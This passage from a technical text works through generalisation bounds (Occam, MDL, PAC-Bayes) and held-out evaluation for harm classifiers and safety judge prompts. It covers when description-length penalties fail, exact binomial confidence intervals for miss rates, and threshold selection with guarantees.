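The sum of training error and Occam penalty is 8.1% for 32 features, 9.5% for 128 and 14.7% for 512, so minimising this bound selects the 32-feature probe, whereas the MDL rule selects the 512-feature probe. The MDL rule adds the bits needed to describe a probe to the bits needed to describe its errors, so the 267 bits for the smaller probe have little effect on the total beside the 28,632 for its errors. The Occam bound takes the square root of the description length divided by the sample size, so even a short description adds a large penalty. The bound still holds for the 512-feature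 probe, but guarantees only that its risk is at most 14.7%. Grünwald and Langford prove that with noisy labels the MDL rule can keep choosing a worse classifier however large the sample, a failure that the next section examines.

The penalty for the 16-token prompt rises from 3.1 to 6.9 points for the miss rate, which is estimated from only 20,000 harmful training examples.

The adapter's bound is vacuous by a wide margin. Reducing its penalty to 10 points would take about 1.4 billion labelled examples, or a description of at most 2,881 bits. Researchers have tried to shorten the descriptions of neural networks enough to obtain useful bounds. In one method that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe, training jointly adjusts the rounded weights and the set of values they can take, to minimise a version of the MDL bound.

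*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists results from this line of work on standard image collections. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a 2019 bound limited the error to 96.5% and a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues limited it to 93.0%. Random guessing has an error of 99.9%, so the bounds are not vacuous, but they are too loose to be of practical use. Lotfi and colleagues lowered theirs to 40.9% by fitting the prior to part of the data. They also argued that many bounds of this kind are best seen as validation bounds, since part of the data in effect serves as a held-out set.

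### A language model as the prior

Akinwande and colleagues applied the bound to the prompts that turn a trained model into a classifier, rather than to the model's weights, which they left unchanged. They used CLIP, which converts images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. To build a classifier, a developer writes one prompt for each category, and CLIP assigns an image to the category whose prompt matches it best.

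The search for prompts imitated a prompt engineer who tunes too heavily on the training data. It built each category's prompt one token at a time, trying every token in CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 and keeping the one with the lowest training error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, the larger CLIP model had a training error of 2.3% and a test error of 2.8%, a much smaller gap than one would expect from such a search.

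If all prompts of the same length have the same prior, the bound on that classifier's error is 12.8%. It falls to 6.3% when another language model, LLaMA-7B, provides the prior. A language model gives a probability for each next token, given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole prompt is the product of these. The prompt's description length is then

L(prompt) = −Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens).

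A predictable phrase takes fewer bits to describe than an odd string of tokens. Describing the prompts with LLaMA, instead of treating all tokens as equally likely, lowered the error bound from 12.8% to 6.3% and the penalty from 10.5 to 4.0 points, which implies that LLaMA's description was roughly a seventh as long. For ImageNet, with prompts written by people, the bound was 31.9% and the test error 25.6%.

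When prompts vary in length, the model must also assign a probability to the prompt ending at each point. Otherwise, the probabilities of all the prompts would add up to more than 1 and violate Kraft's inequality.

The formula in the paper comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average risk of a classifier drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. The penalty in the bound depends on how far that distribution is from the prior P. When the distribution puts all its weight on one prompt h, the distance is ln(1/P(h)), and the formula becomes the Occam bound with slightly larger constants.

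Two further experiments support the explanation that prompts have little room to overfit. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced more and more CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, training and test accuracy fell together, so the search could not find prompts that memorised the noise. They also added description length to the search as a penalty, as in SRM. This tightened the bounds at comparable accuracy but did not make the prompts noticeably more coherent as English.

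However, a classifier with a better bound is not always more accurate. With only 20 examples per category on CIFAR-10, the prompts had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%, while a linear probe on CLIP's features had a test error of 3.8% and a bound of 259%. A developer who chose by the bound would have picked the prompts, which had more than three times the test error of the linear probe.

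### When the judge has already seen the examples

The description of a prompt leaves out the judge model, which may have billions of weights. This is valid only if the judge does not depend on the labelled sample, because the proof treats each prompt as a fixed classifier and applies Hoeffding's inequality to its errors. If a company trained the judge on the same examples, every classifier on the list depends on the sample, and a low training error may only mean that the judge has memorised the labels.

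Akinwande and colleagues state this condition for CLIP's image encoder but say they could not verify it, because OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training data. They cite an analysis in the original CLIP paper that found overlap with the evaluation data had a relatively small effect. The language model that supplies the prior must meet the same condition, because otherwise P(h) depends on the sample. The model whose activations a probe reads must also meet it.

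The condition is hard to meet with safety data. Many jailbreak collections are public, so a model trained on web text may have been trained on the prompts and their labels. This could explain why Qwen3Guard did much worse on newly written prompts than on public ones in Young's comparison, though the new prompts may also have been harder. A developer can avoid the problem by computing the bound on examples written privately after both models were trained.

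### Small samples and more informative priors

The image experiments used large samples, but people often tune a judge prompt on a few hundred examples. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tested whether a better prior could compensate for having so few examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash had to decide whether online comments from the ETHOS collection were hate speech, a task close to moderation.

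The prior became more informative when the language model read an introduction before scoring the prompt. One condition had no introduction, and another used two sentences announcing that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow. The handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" takes 57 bits without this introduction and 39 bits with it.

The search began with a prompt and edited it over 200 steps in response to earlier results. One version minimised only the training error, and the others minimised a bound at 90% confidence. The table converts the published log-probabilities to bits.

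| Prompt | Text before the prompt | Bits | Training error | Test error | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | None | 57 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 197.7% |
| Handwritten | Introduction | 39 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 149.7% |
| Searched for accuracy | Introduction | 120 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163.0% |
| Searched for the bound | None | 64 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| Searched for the bound | Introduction | 25 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
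| Searched for the bound | Optimised text | 42 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The search for accuracy produced a long question that listed race, religion and other characteristics, and its error rose from 8.7% in training to 14.1% on the test data. With the introduction in place, the search for the lowest bound produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a higher training error but a lower test error. A description-length penalty should produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the experiment covered a single task and the 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap.

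The best bound, 46.8%, also needs a correction. Madras and colleagues used a formula that improves on the Occam bound when the training error is small:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(2·R̂(h)·c) + 2c, where c = ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

For the winning prompt, R̂(h) is 0.131, ln(1/P(h)) is 17.4, m is 160 and δ is 0.1, so c is 0.143 and the bound is 61%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of random guessing. The published figure, like those in other rows recalculated for 160 examples, matches the formula only if the last term is c instead of 2c. The formula simplifies a sharper inequality, which gives about 37% when solved numerically for the same inputs. All these bounds assume a sample size fixed in advance, but the search tested the more accurate prompts on more examples.

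For the last row of the table, Madras and colleagues optimised the preceding text to make four prompts from an earlier run on the same task more probable. Their theory allows a prior that depends on data only if the calculation accounts for that dependence, such as by computing the bound on separate examples. They do not say whether the earlier run used separate examples. If it did not, the bound in that row is invalid.

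With 100,000 examples, the differences between these prompts would matter much less. The Occam penalty would be 1.0 points for the 25-bit prompt and 2.1 for the 120-bit one.

### Prompt length and sample size

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, asked how many examples a prompt of a given length needs. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, as opposed to the adjustable numbers of a soft prompt. They count an example as a success if the model gives the correct answer a sufficiently high probability. For a vocabulary of T tokens and N examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the success rate of every prompt of up to L tokens differs between the sample and the whole distribution by at most

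( √(8L·ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5·ln(1/δ)) ) / √N.

They present this as the first generalisation result for prompting that they know of, although Akinwande and colleagues had published theirs three years earlier. The new bound is also weaker than the Occam bound. With 100,000 examples and a vocabulary of 128,000, it allows a gap of 12.7 points for a 16-token prompt and 22.1 for a 50-token prompt, while the Occam bound allows 3.1 and 5.4. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points for a 50-token prompt, the new bound requires about 1.9 million examples and the Occam bound about 118,000.

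They add a result in the other direction. If the prompt has at least N(2 − ln ε)/ln T tokens, some language model and distribution exist for which, with probability 1 − ε, some prompt of that length has a gap of at least 1 − ε. For 100,000 examples and ε = 0.05, that length is about 42,500 tokens. The proof constructs a model in which every possible sample has its own prompt, which makes the model answer correctly on that sample and incorrectly on everything else, much like the program that memorises its training texts. The number of examples must therefore grow in proportion to the prompt's length for the guarantee to hold for every model and distribution. The construction does not show that any existing judge behaves this way.

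The result is relevant to judges such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which take a written policy as their prompt. If the code gives all tokens equal probability, a 2,000-token policy has an Occam penalty of 34.3 points for 100,000 examples. But the developer usually writes most of the policy before looking at the labelled examples, so the code can start from that draft and describe only later changes. Replacing one token takes 11 bits for its position and 17 for the new token. Ten replacements therefore take 284 bits, including 4 to state their number, and the penalty falls to 3.2 points.

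## Where complexity penalties fail and how held-out selection compares

People who label texts for harm often disagree about borderline cases, so even the best classifier doesn't match some labels. This noise can make the minimum description length rule choose a worse classifier, because the rule counts the bits needed to describe a classifier and to list the labels it doesn't match. A long enough list of classifiers may contain one that matches the noisy labels by luck, and describing that classifier can take fewer bits than listing the best classifier's errors. Grünwald and Langford prove that on some problems this happens at every large sample size, so the rule never converges to the best classifier.

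### Why more data does not help

The theorem concerns an infinite list of classifiers in which one has risk L* and all the others have a higher risk, L′. If L′ is below H(L*)/2, the probability that MDL chooses one of the worse classifiers approaches 1 as the sample grows. Here H is the binary entropy,

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

and m·H(p) is approximately the number of bits needed to list the errors of a classifier that errs on a share p of m examples. The largest gap that the theorem covers is 16 percentage points, between a best classifier with a risk of 20% and others with a risk of 36%.

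Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, found the exact limit, using a simpler construction. Each bad classifier errs on each text with probability L′, independently of the others. The chance that a particular one matches all m labels is (1 − L′)^m, so there is probably a perfect match among the first (1 − L′)^(−m) or slightly more. Stating its position in the list takes about m·log₂(1/(1 − L′)) bits, and it has no errors to list. The good classifier has a short description, but its errors take about m·H(L*) bits. The lucky classifier has the shorter total code if

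L′ < 1 − 2^(−H(L*)).

Suppose the good classifier has a risk L* of 10% and the lucky one has a risk L′ of 25%. With 100,000 examples, the code length is about 46,900 bits for the good classifier and about 41,500 for the lucky one. MDL therefore selects the lucky classifier, which makes no training errors. Doubling the sample doubles both code lengths, so the choice stays the same.

Zhu and Srebro also prove that, whatever the code and the distribution of texts, the expected risk of MDL's choice ends up no higher than 1 − 2^(−H(L*)), where L* is the risk of the best simple classifier. If that risk is 1%, the limit is about 5.4%, and if it is 10%, the limit is about 28%. The ratio of the limit to L* grows without bound as L* approaches zero, so no fixed multiple of L* covers every case. The limit is below 50% whenever L* is below 50%, but once L* is above 5.9%, the limit exceeds 20%, which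 is the risk of never flagging anything in the running example.

### When the failure can occur

The failure requires a very rich set of classifiers. It cannot persist as data grows if the class has finite VC dimension. For a finite list of n classifiers, the analysis by Grünwald and Langford implies that the failure can occur while the number of examples is below log₂ n. With 100,000 examples, the 4,096-feature probes from the earlier tables do not meet this condition, since 8-bit weights allow only 2^32,779 of them. Adapters with 10 million 4-bit weights easily meet it, as do judge prompts longer than about 5,900 tokens.

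The kind of noise also matters. Standard MDL eventually finds the best possible classifier if it is in the list and annotators flip every label with the same probability, whatever the text. However, Zhu and Srebro point out that no sample size is large enough for all problems of this kind. At any sample size, the worst-case risk over these problems stays above L*, the best classifier's error rate. In the limit, that risk is at most 2L*(1 − L*), or 18% when L* is 10%.

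Annotators are unlikely to disagree about harm equally often for every text. They will probably agree about a request for bomb-making instructions more often than about a question on picking locks. Grünwald and Langford show that text-dependent noise is enough to make complexity penalties fail, even if the list of candidates contains the best possible classifier.

MDL can fail even when the prior is correct. In one version of the result, the best classifier is drawn at random from the prior, yet MDL still ends up more than 5 percentage points worse than a rule that minimises the Occam bound. The proof requires a code in which the k-th classifier on the list takes only about log₂ k bits. When the best risk is 10%, the proof covers limiting risks of up to 23.4% with this code, but only up to 11.7% with a code that takes twice as many bits.

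### How much weight a description should carry

Minimising the Occam bound works because the penalty is the square root of the ratio of description length to sample size. In the example with risks of 10% and 25%, the lucky classifier's description grows in proportion to the sample size, so its penalty stays at about 38 percentage points. The good classifier's description has a fixed length, so its penalty shrinks towards zero. With 100,000 examples and a prior of 0.1, the good classifier's bound is about 10.5%. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule is consistent, meaning that the risk of the classifier it selects approaches the lowest on the list as the sample grows.

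Zhu and Srebro compare the two approaches by giving the description an adjustable weight, λ. Their rule minimises

λ·L(h) + log₂ C(m, k).

Standard MDL has λ = 1, so it accepts an extra bit of description whenever doing so shortens the list of errors by more than one bit. Any fixed λ has the same defect to some degree. With λ = 5, for example, the formula gives a limit of about 12% when the best simple classifier has a risk of 10%.

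The rule is consistent only if its weight on description length grows without limit as the number of examples, m, increases, but stays well below m/log m. The best growth rate is about √m, which roughly matches structural risk minimisation. For 100,000 examples, √m is 316, so each extra bit of description has to remove at least 316 bits of errors. With this weight, the lucky classifier's total rises to 13 million bits, while the good one's stays below 50,000.

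A weight λ that is too large causes underfitting. Zhu and Srebro illustrate this with a good classifier that has a prior of 0.1 and a bad one that has a prior of 0.9, so the good classifier's description is 3.2 bits longer. If λ is above 10m, those bits add more than 31m to its total, while a list of errors takes at most m bits. The rule therefore chooses the bad classifier at every sample size, even if its risk is close to 50%.

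The next table shows how much the choice of probe depends on the penalty weight at a realistic sample size. It uses the five probes from the earlier tables, with the same hypothetical training errors and description lengths.

| Weight λ | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | 4,096 features |
| 0.36 to 1.1 | 512 features |
| 1.1 to 8.8 | 128 features |
| 8.8 to 155 | 32 features |
| 155 to about 190 | 8 features |
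| Above about 190 | The program that never flags anything |

With λ equal to √m, the rule would choose the program that never flags anything. The theory determines how fast the weight should grow, but not the constant that multiplies √m. Zhu and Srebro's bound suggests a weight of √(m/(L(h*) + log₂ m)), where h* is the best simple classifier. The weight is 19 if h* is the 32-feature probe, but a developer would need to know the best classifier's description length to use the formula.

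*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) extends the analysis to rules that choose a probability distribution over classifiers, which can include probes with unrounded weights. The worst-case limit is the same function of L* and λ. The paper also shows that changing λ is equivalent to changing the prior on the noise rate as the sample grows. A prior that is fixed for all sample sizes does not remove the overfitting.

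### An experiment with 100 intervals

These theorems describe the worst case. Kearns and colleagues compared two penalties with held-out selection on an artificial problem where they could calculate every classifier's true risk. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label alternated across 100 equal-width intervals, and they flipped each label with 20% probability. Class d contained every function that switches label at most d times, so its VC dimension was d.

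An exact algorithm found the function with the fewest training errors in each class. Three rules then chose among these functions:

- The variant of Vapnik's rule, without the logarithmic factor, minimised R̂ + (d/m)·(1 + √(1 + R̂·m/d)), where R̂ is the training error.
- The MDL rule minimised H(R̂) + H(d/m). The second term is the cost per example of stating where the function switches.
- The hold-out rule trained on 90% of the examples and chose the function with the lowest error on the other 10%.

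Kearns and colleagues tried samples of up to 3,000 examples, averaged the results over ten trials and measured risk against the noise-free labels. MDL had the lowest risk for samples of up to nearly 1,000 examples, and sometimes beat Vapnik's rule by a wide margin. Between about 1,000 and 2,500, Vapnik's rule had the lowest risk, while MDL's stayed near 20%. Above 2,500, MDL's risk dropped to the level of Vapnik's, and the hold-out rule's was slightly higher. The hold-out rule was never the best, but it stayed fairly close to whichever penalty was best and clearly beat each penalty where that penalty was weak.

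The number of switches explains these results. Vapnik's rule began with too few and reached 100 at about 1,500 examples. For a long time, MDL chose the simplest function with no training errors, which reproduced every flipped label. Kearns and colleagues estimate how many switches this takes as

d₀ = 2η(1 − η)m + (1 − 2η)²s,

where η is the noise rate and s is the true number of intervals. Two neighbouring examples from the same interval have different labels when exactly one of them is flipped, which has probability 2η(1 − η). This accounts for most of the switches.

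With 2,000 examples, d₀ is 676. The table gives the total code length for three functions, assuming the 100-switch function errs only on the flipped labels. The last column multiplies the code length of the switches by 1.25.

| Function | 2,000 examples | 4,000 examples | 2,000 examples, switches × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switches | 2,000 bits | 4,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 100 switches | 2,017 bits | 3,562 bits | 2,160 bits |
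| Matches every label | 1,846 bits | 3,656 bits | 2,307 bits |

The function that memorises the noise has the shortest code at 2,000 examples, but the correct function has the shortest at 4,000. MDL therefore goes from choosing a function with more than a thousand switches to choosing one with 100, which produced the sudden drop in its risk in the experiment.

MDL overfits for longer when the labels are noisier. With 40% of labels flipped, it was still reproducing the noise at 15,000 examples, and its risk remained near 40%. By the same calculation, the jump should come at about 36,000 examples. This estimate is rough, because for 20% noise the calculation gives about 3,300 examples, which is later than the jump in the experiment. Without noise, the three rules performed similarly.

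Changing the size of a penalty did not help overall, because it improved results at some sample sizes and worsened them at others. Multiplying MDL's complexity penalty by 1.25 led it to choose no switches until the sample approached 2,000, as the last column predicts, and this raised its risk on small samples. Halving the penalty in Vapnik's rule reduced its risk on small samples, but the rule then began to fit the noise and took even longer than MDL to return to 100 switches.

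The experiment is weaker evidence against MDL in general. Grünwald and Langford report a reply by Viswanathan and colleagues (1999), who blamed the code for ignoring how precisely it stated the switch positions. With a slightly different code, MDL apparently did well on the same problem. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that other codes might perform better and describe their own rule as "MDL-inspired". Still, two reasonable codes can lead a developer to very different choices, and the training data do not show which code to trust.

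### The cost of withholding training data

Held-out selection avoids the choice of a penalty, but every example in the selection set is one fewer for training. Kearns and colleagues bound this cost for any individual problem. Suppose the developer withholds a fraction γ of m examples, and let M be any other selection rule whose chosen complexity grows no faster than a fixed power of m. With probability at least 1 − δ,

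hold-out risk with m examples ≤ risk of M with (1 − γ)m examples + O( √( ln(m/δ) / (γm) ) ).

The proof starts by training one candidate from each class on the first (1 − γ)m examples. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply that all the candidates' held-out errors are probably close to their risks. The candidate with the lowest held-out error therefore has nearly the lowest risk. If M were given the same training examples, it would choose from the same candidates, so its choice could not have lower risk than the best of them.

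The bound reflects a tradeoff, because withholding more data makes the comparison more accurate but leaves less for training. Label noise multiplies the bound's allowance for chance in the comparison by 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the fraction of labels that annotators flip. This factor is 1.1 when they flip 5% of labels, 1.7 at 20% and 5 at 40%.

When the sample is large, withholding some of it from training usually does little harm. In the running example, the developer has 110,000 labelled examples and trains on 100,000. If the excess risk from imperfect training falls in proportion to 1/√m, withholding the other 10,000 increases it by about 5%, for example from 1 percentage point to 1.05. Kearns and colleagues conclude that held-out selection should be competitive with any other rule when excess risk falls gradually like this.

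Withholding data can reduce accuracy much more if performance improves suddenly at a certain sample size. Suppose each input has 2,000 binary features, and the label depends on whether an odd number of the features in an unknown subset are present. A learner needs about 2,000 noise-free examples to identify the subset, and with many fewer it does no better than chance. A developer with 2,100 examples could solve the problem by training on all of them. Withholding 10% would leave only 1,890 for training, and every candidate would probably be useless.

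The developer could use held-out data to choose a method, then retrain with that method on all the data. This puts the held-out examples to use in training, but the held-out error was measured on the classifier from before retraining. Measuring the retrained classifier's error requires fresh examples.

### A handicap of every fixed penalty

Sudden improvements can make held-out selection fail, but fixed penalties have a more general weakness. Kearns and colleagues consider every rule that chooses a class using only its training error and its complexity relative to the sample size, with a score that gets worse as either increases. This covers the versions of Vapnik's rule and MDL in the experiment. For any sample size, they describe two problems such that every rule of this kind does worse than the best available choice on at least one of them, by at least a constant that does not depend on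 the sample size.

In one problem, every correct label is "benign", but annotators flip some labels at random. The best classifier has no switches. Allowing more switches steadily reduces the training error, but only by fitting noise. In the other problem, the odd-or-even rule determines the label from m/2 features. A classifier must use all m/2 of them to do better than chance on new examples, and one that does can be perfect.

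To solve the second problem, a rule has to accept a complexity of m/2 to get zero training error. The same complexity also gives zero training error in the first problem, where the proof makes the training errors of the simplest classes at least as high as in the second. Since the rule uses only complexity and training error, it has to reject the simplest classes in the first problem too, and so it fits the noise. Held-out data distinguish the two problems because the complex classifier does well on new examples in the second and badly in the first.

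The theorem is compatible with the consistency of the Occam bound rule because consistency concerns one fixed problem as the sample grows, while Kearns and colleagues construct a new pair of problems for each sample size. They acknowledge this as a limitation, along with the unusually sudden improvement in the odd-or-even problem. Their proof omits the details of one adjustment to that problem. The theorem does not cover the penalties that Bartlett and colleagues compute by retraining on altered labels, because those penalties use more information about the sample than the training error.

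The theorem still shows that a developer who uses a fixed penalty assumes that a given training error and complexity imply roughly the same risk on every problem. A linear probe and a fine-tuned guard model may overfit to very different degrees for reasons that VC dimension and description length do not capture. Comparing them on held-out data does not require this assumption.

### Where penalties remain useful

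Penalties are most attractive when labels are scarce. With 200 labelled examples, 40 of them harmful, a 10% hold-out would contain about four harmful texts, so each miss would add about 25 percentage points to the measured miss rate. A penalty lets the developer train on all 200 examples and still account for overfitting.

The evidence for using penalties when labels are few is mixed. In the interval experiment, on samples of fewer than about 1,000 examples, MDL beat the hold-out rule but Vapnik's rule did worse than it. Madras and colleagues' experiment with judge prompts gives penalties only weak support. A developer with few labels has little evidence to decide which penalty suits the problem.

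Multi-fold cross-validation is another option for small samples. The developer divides the examples into several parts, withholds each part in turn, trains on the rest and averages the errors. Every example then contributes to both training and comparison. Kearns and colleagues expect this to work well on many problems, but their theorems do not cover it because the training and test sets overlap across rounds. Cross-validation also multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of rounds.

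With more labels, a developer can use a penalty to choose which candidates to test on held-out data. An automated search for judge prompts might produce 10,000 of them. Running each on 10,000 held-out texts would take 100 million calls to the judge model, while testing only the best 50 would take 500,000. The developer can choose those 50 by ranking the prompts on training error plus a description-length penalty, which takes little extra computation because every prompt's training error was already measured during the search. The developer can then compare the 50 on the selection set.

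A penalty used to shortlist candidates only has to keep a good one among the finalists, and the developer can vary its weight. In the example with five probes, varying the weight from 1 to 150 selects the probes with 512, 128 and 32 features, and the developer can then use the selection set to choose among those three. This shortlist excludes the 4,096-feature probe, which might have the lowest risk, so with only five candidates it is safer to test them all. With thousands of candidate prompts, the developer can reserve a few places for complex prompts with low training error, in case the penalty is wrong for the problem.

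## How much held-out data one classifier needs

After choosing a classifier, a developer can measure its miss rate on the 2,000 harmful held-out examples and its false-positive rate on the 8,000 benign ones. The total number of errors can be misleading about both rates.

Suppose the classifier misses 20 harmful examples and flags 8 benign ones in a held-out set of 10,000. Its overall error rate is 0.28%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19% to 0.40%. But its measured miss rate is 1%, and even the lower end of the interval for that rate, 0.61%, is above the whole interval for the overall error rate. The overall error rate would be the same if all 28 errors were misses or if all 28 were false positives.

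### The exact binomial interval

The 3.0-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 2,000 harmful examples is too wide to say much about a miss rate of 1%. A better interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. If the classifier's true miss rate is p and the n harmful examples are independent, the probability of k or fewer misses is

P[X ≤ k] = Σ C(n, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k.

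This probability falls as p rises, and the upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which the probability equals δ. The true rate exceeds this limit only if the developer has drawn an unusually lucky sample, which happens with probability at most δ. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes this bound as essentially perfectly tight. The bound needs no assumptions beyond those of Hoeffding's inequality.

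For a two-sided interval, the developer allows a failure probability of δ/2 at each end. This gives the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) expresses its ends as quantiles of beta distributions, which most statistical software can compute. The next table applies both versions to the running example.

| Result | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval | Exact 95% upper limit | Hoeffding 95% upper limit |
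|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 2,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.18% | 0.15% | 2.7% |
| 20 misses in 2,000 | 1.0% | 0.61% to 1.54% | 1.45% | 3.7% |
| 8 false positives in 8,000 | 0.10% | 0.04% to 0.20% | 0.18% | 1.5% |

The one-sided upper limit is the relevant figure for a claim such as "the miss rate is below 1.5%". A developer who states one limit for misses and another for false positives, each at 95% confidence, can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

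Hoeffding's inequality gives too wide an interval here because it uses the same margin for every error rate, and that margin must be wide enough for a rate of 50%. With 2,000 examples, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points when the true rate is 50% but only 0.2 points when it is 1%. The exact interval has less of an advantage at higher error rates. For the classifier that missed 200 of 2,000 examples, the exact interval is 8.7% to 11.4%, compared with 7.0% to 13.0% from Hoeffding.

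Introductory textbooks usually give a different interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured error rate. It treats the number of errors as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when errors are rare. With zero errors, the interval has zero width, which would mean the classifier is certainly perfect. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that this nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5% only 79.2% of the time with 592 examples, compared with 94.5% with 591. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which have a probability of about 15%. The upper end of their interval is about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 examples.

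Exact intervals are wider than necessary for most true rates, so Brown and colleagues recommend better approximations. Thulin's formula for the average width suggests that the extra width is about 1/n, or 0.05 percentage points for 2,000 examples. That is small enough to accept for a safety claim, which should not fail more often than stated.

Thulin also gives a formula for the sample size that achieves a desired average width. If the developer expects a miss rate of about 1% and wants a 95% interval one percentage point wide, the formula gives 1,716 harmful examples. An interval half as wide requires 6,479.

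### Zero misses and the rule of three

When the classifier misses nothing, the binomial formula reduces to a single term. The probability of no misses in n harmful examples is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the upper limit is close to 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Under the exact formula, it takes 299 harmful examples without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. With Hoeffding's inequality, a one-sided margin of 0.1 percentage points would require about 1.5 million harmful examples.

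These are the smallest samples that could support such a claim, and a good classifier can easily fail a test this strict. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 examples. The developer can instead plan a larger test that tolerates some misses. For the same 1% limit, the test can allow one miss in 473 examples, two in 628 or 12 in 2,000. The same classifier would pass the 2,000-example test about 79% of the time. The developer has to fix the sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps adding examples until the result looks good will eventually certify some bad classifiers.

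Published safety evaluations often use samples smaller than this. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its guard limited the success rate of six jailbreak attacks to at most 1%, using 100 harmful prompts from each of two public collections. If 1% means one success in 100 prompts, the exact upper limit is 4.7%, and even no successes would leave a limit of 3.0%. Pooling the six attacks would give more trials, but they are not independent if the attacks reuse the same prompts. The attack success rate is also not quite the guard's miss rate, because the protected model may refuse prompts that the guard misses.

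If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would have to label about three million random requests from ordinary traffic to collect 299 harmful ones. Most developers therefore write harmful examples or take them from public collections, and the interval then describes the miss rate on examples of that kind.

### Rare harm and wrong flags

Low error rates do not ensure that most flags are correct. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful. If a share π of traffic is harmful, M is the miss rate and F the false-positive rate, then

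precision = π(1 − M) / ( π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F ).

A precision figure means little without the share of harmful examples in the test. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of benign ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. In a million requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be only about 9%. On the held-out examples, a fifth of which are harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.6%.

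Catching every harmful request would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Precision depends much more on the false-positive rate. With 8 false positives in 8,000 benign examples, the exact confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.04% to 0.20%, which corresponds to a precision of 19% down to 5%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, and showing this would take about 30,000 benign examples with no false positives.

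A developer can measure precision without labelling all those examples. They can run the classifier on a million random requests and have people check only the 1,100 or so that it flags. If 99 of those are harmful, the exact interval for precision is roughly 7% to 11%. This check does not measure the miss rate, because nobody looks at the requests that the classifier let through.

Whether a precision of 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. It may be fine if the flag only sends the text to a classifier that uses more compute, as in a cascade. If each flag suspends an account, ten innocent users would lose access for every guilty one.

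### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

If a developer wants a miss rate of at most 1% and raises the threshold until 20 of the 2,000 harmful held-out examples (exactly 1%) get through, the true miss rate will exceed 1% about half the time. This is because the measured rate is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated datasets and a 5% limit on one type of error. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate within the limit, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

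They propose an algorithm for Neyman–Pearson classification, which minimises one error rate while keeping the other below a ceiling. To cap the miss rate at α, the developer scores n harmful examples that played no part in training and sorts the scores. The number of misses to allow is the largest k for which

P[Bin(n, α) ≤ k] ≤ δ,

where Bin(n, α) is the number of misses in n examples when the true miss rate is exactly α. The developer then sets the threshold at the (k + 1)th-lowest score, so that exactly k harmful examples score below it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of these examples, the true miss rate is at most α.

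For 2,000 harmful examples and a ceiling of 1%, k is 12. The same method can cap the false-positive rate using benign examples. With 8,000 of them and a ceiling of 0.1%, it allows 3 false positives, although 0.1% of 8,000 is 8. No threshold qualifies if there are fewer examples than the rule of three requires, which is 59 for a ceiling of 5% and 299 for 1%.

The threshold in the first case depends only on the harmful examples, so the benign examples are still fresh test data. The developer can count the false positives at that threshold and calculate an ordinary exact confidence interval for the false positive rate. The algorithm does not guarantee any limit on this rate, which depends on how well the scoring program separates harmful examples from benign ones.

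In theory, the best score is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the text among harmful examples divided by its probability among benign ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no classifier has a lower miss rate than one that thresholds this ratio at the same false-positive rate. Lek and colleagues designed their guard's score to estimate the logarithm of this ratio. The guard may not be optimal, because a language model's estimates are not the true probabilities. The ceiling on the chosen error rate still holds, because the algorithm uses only the order of the scores.

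#### Learn then Test

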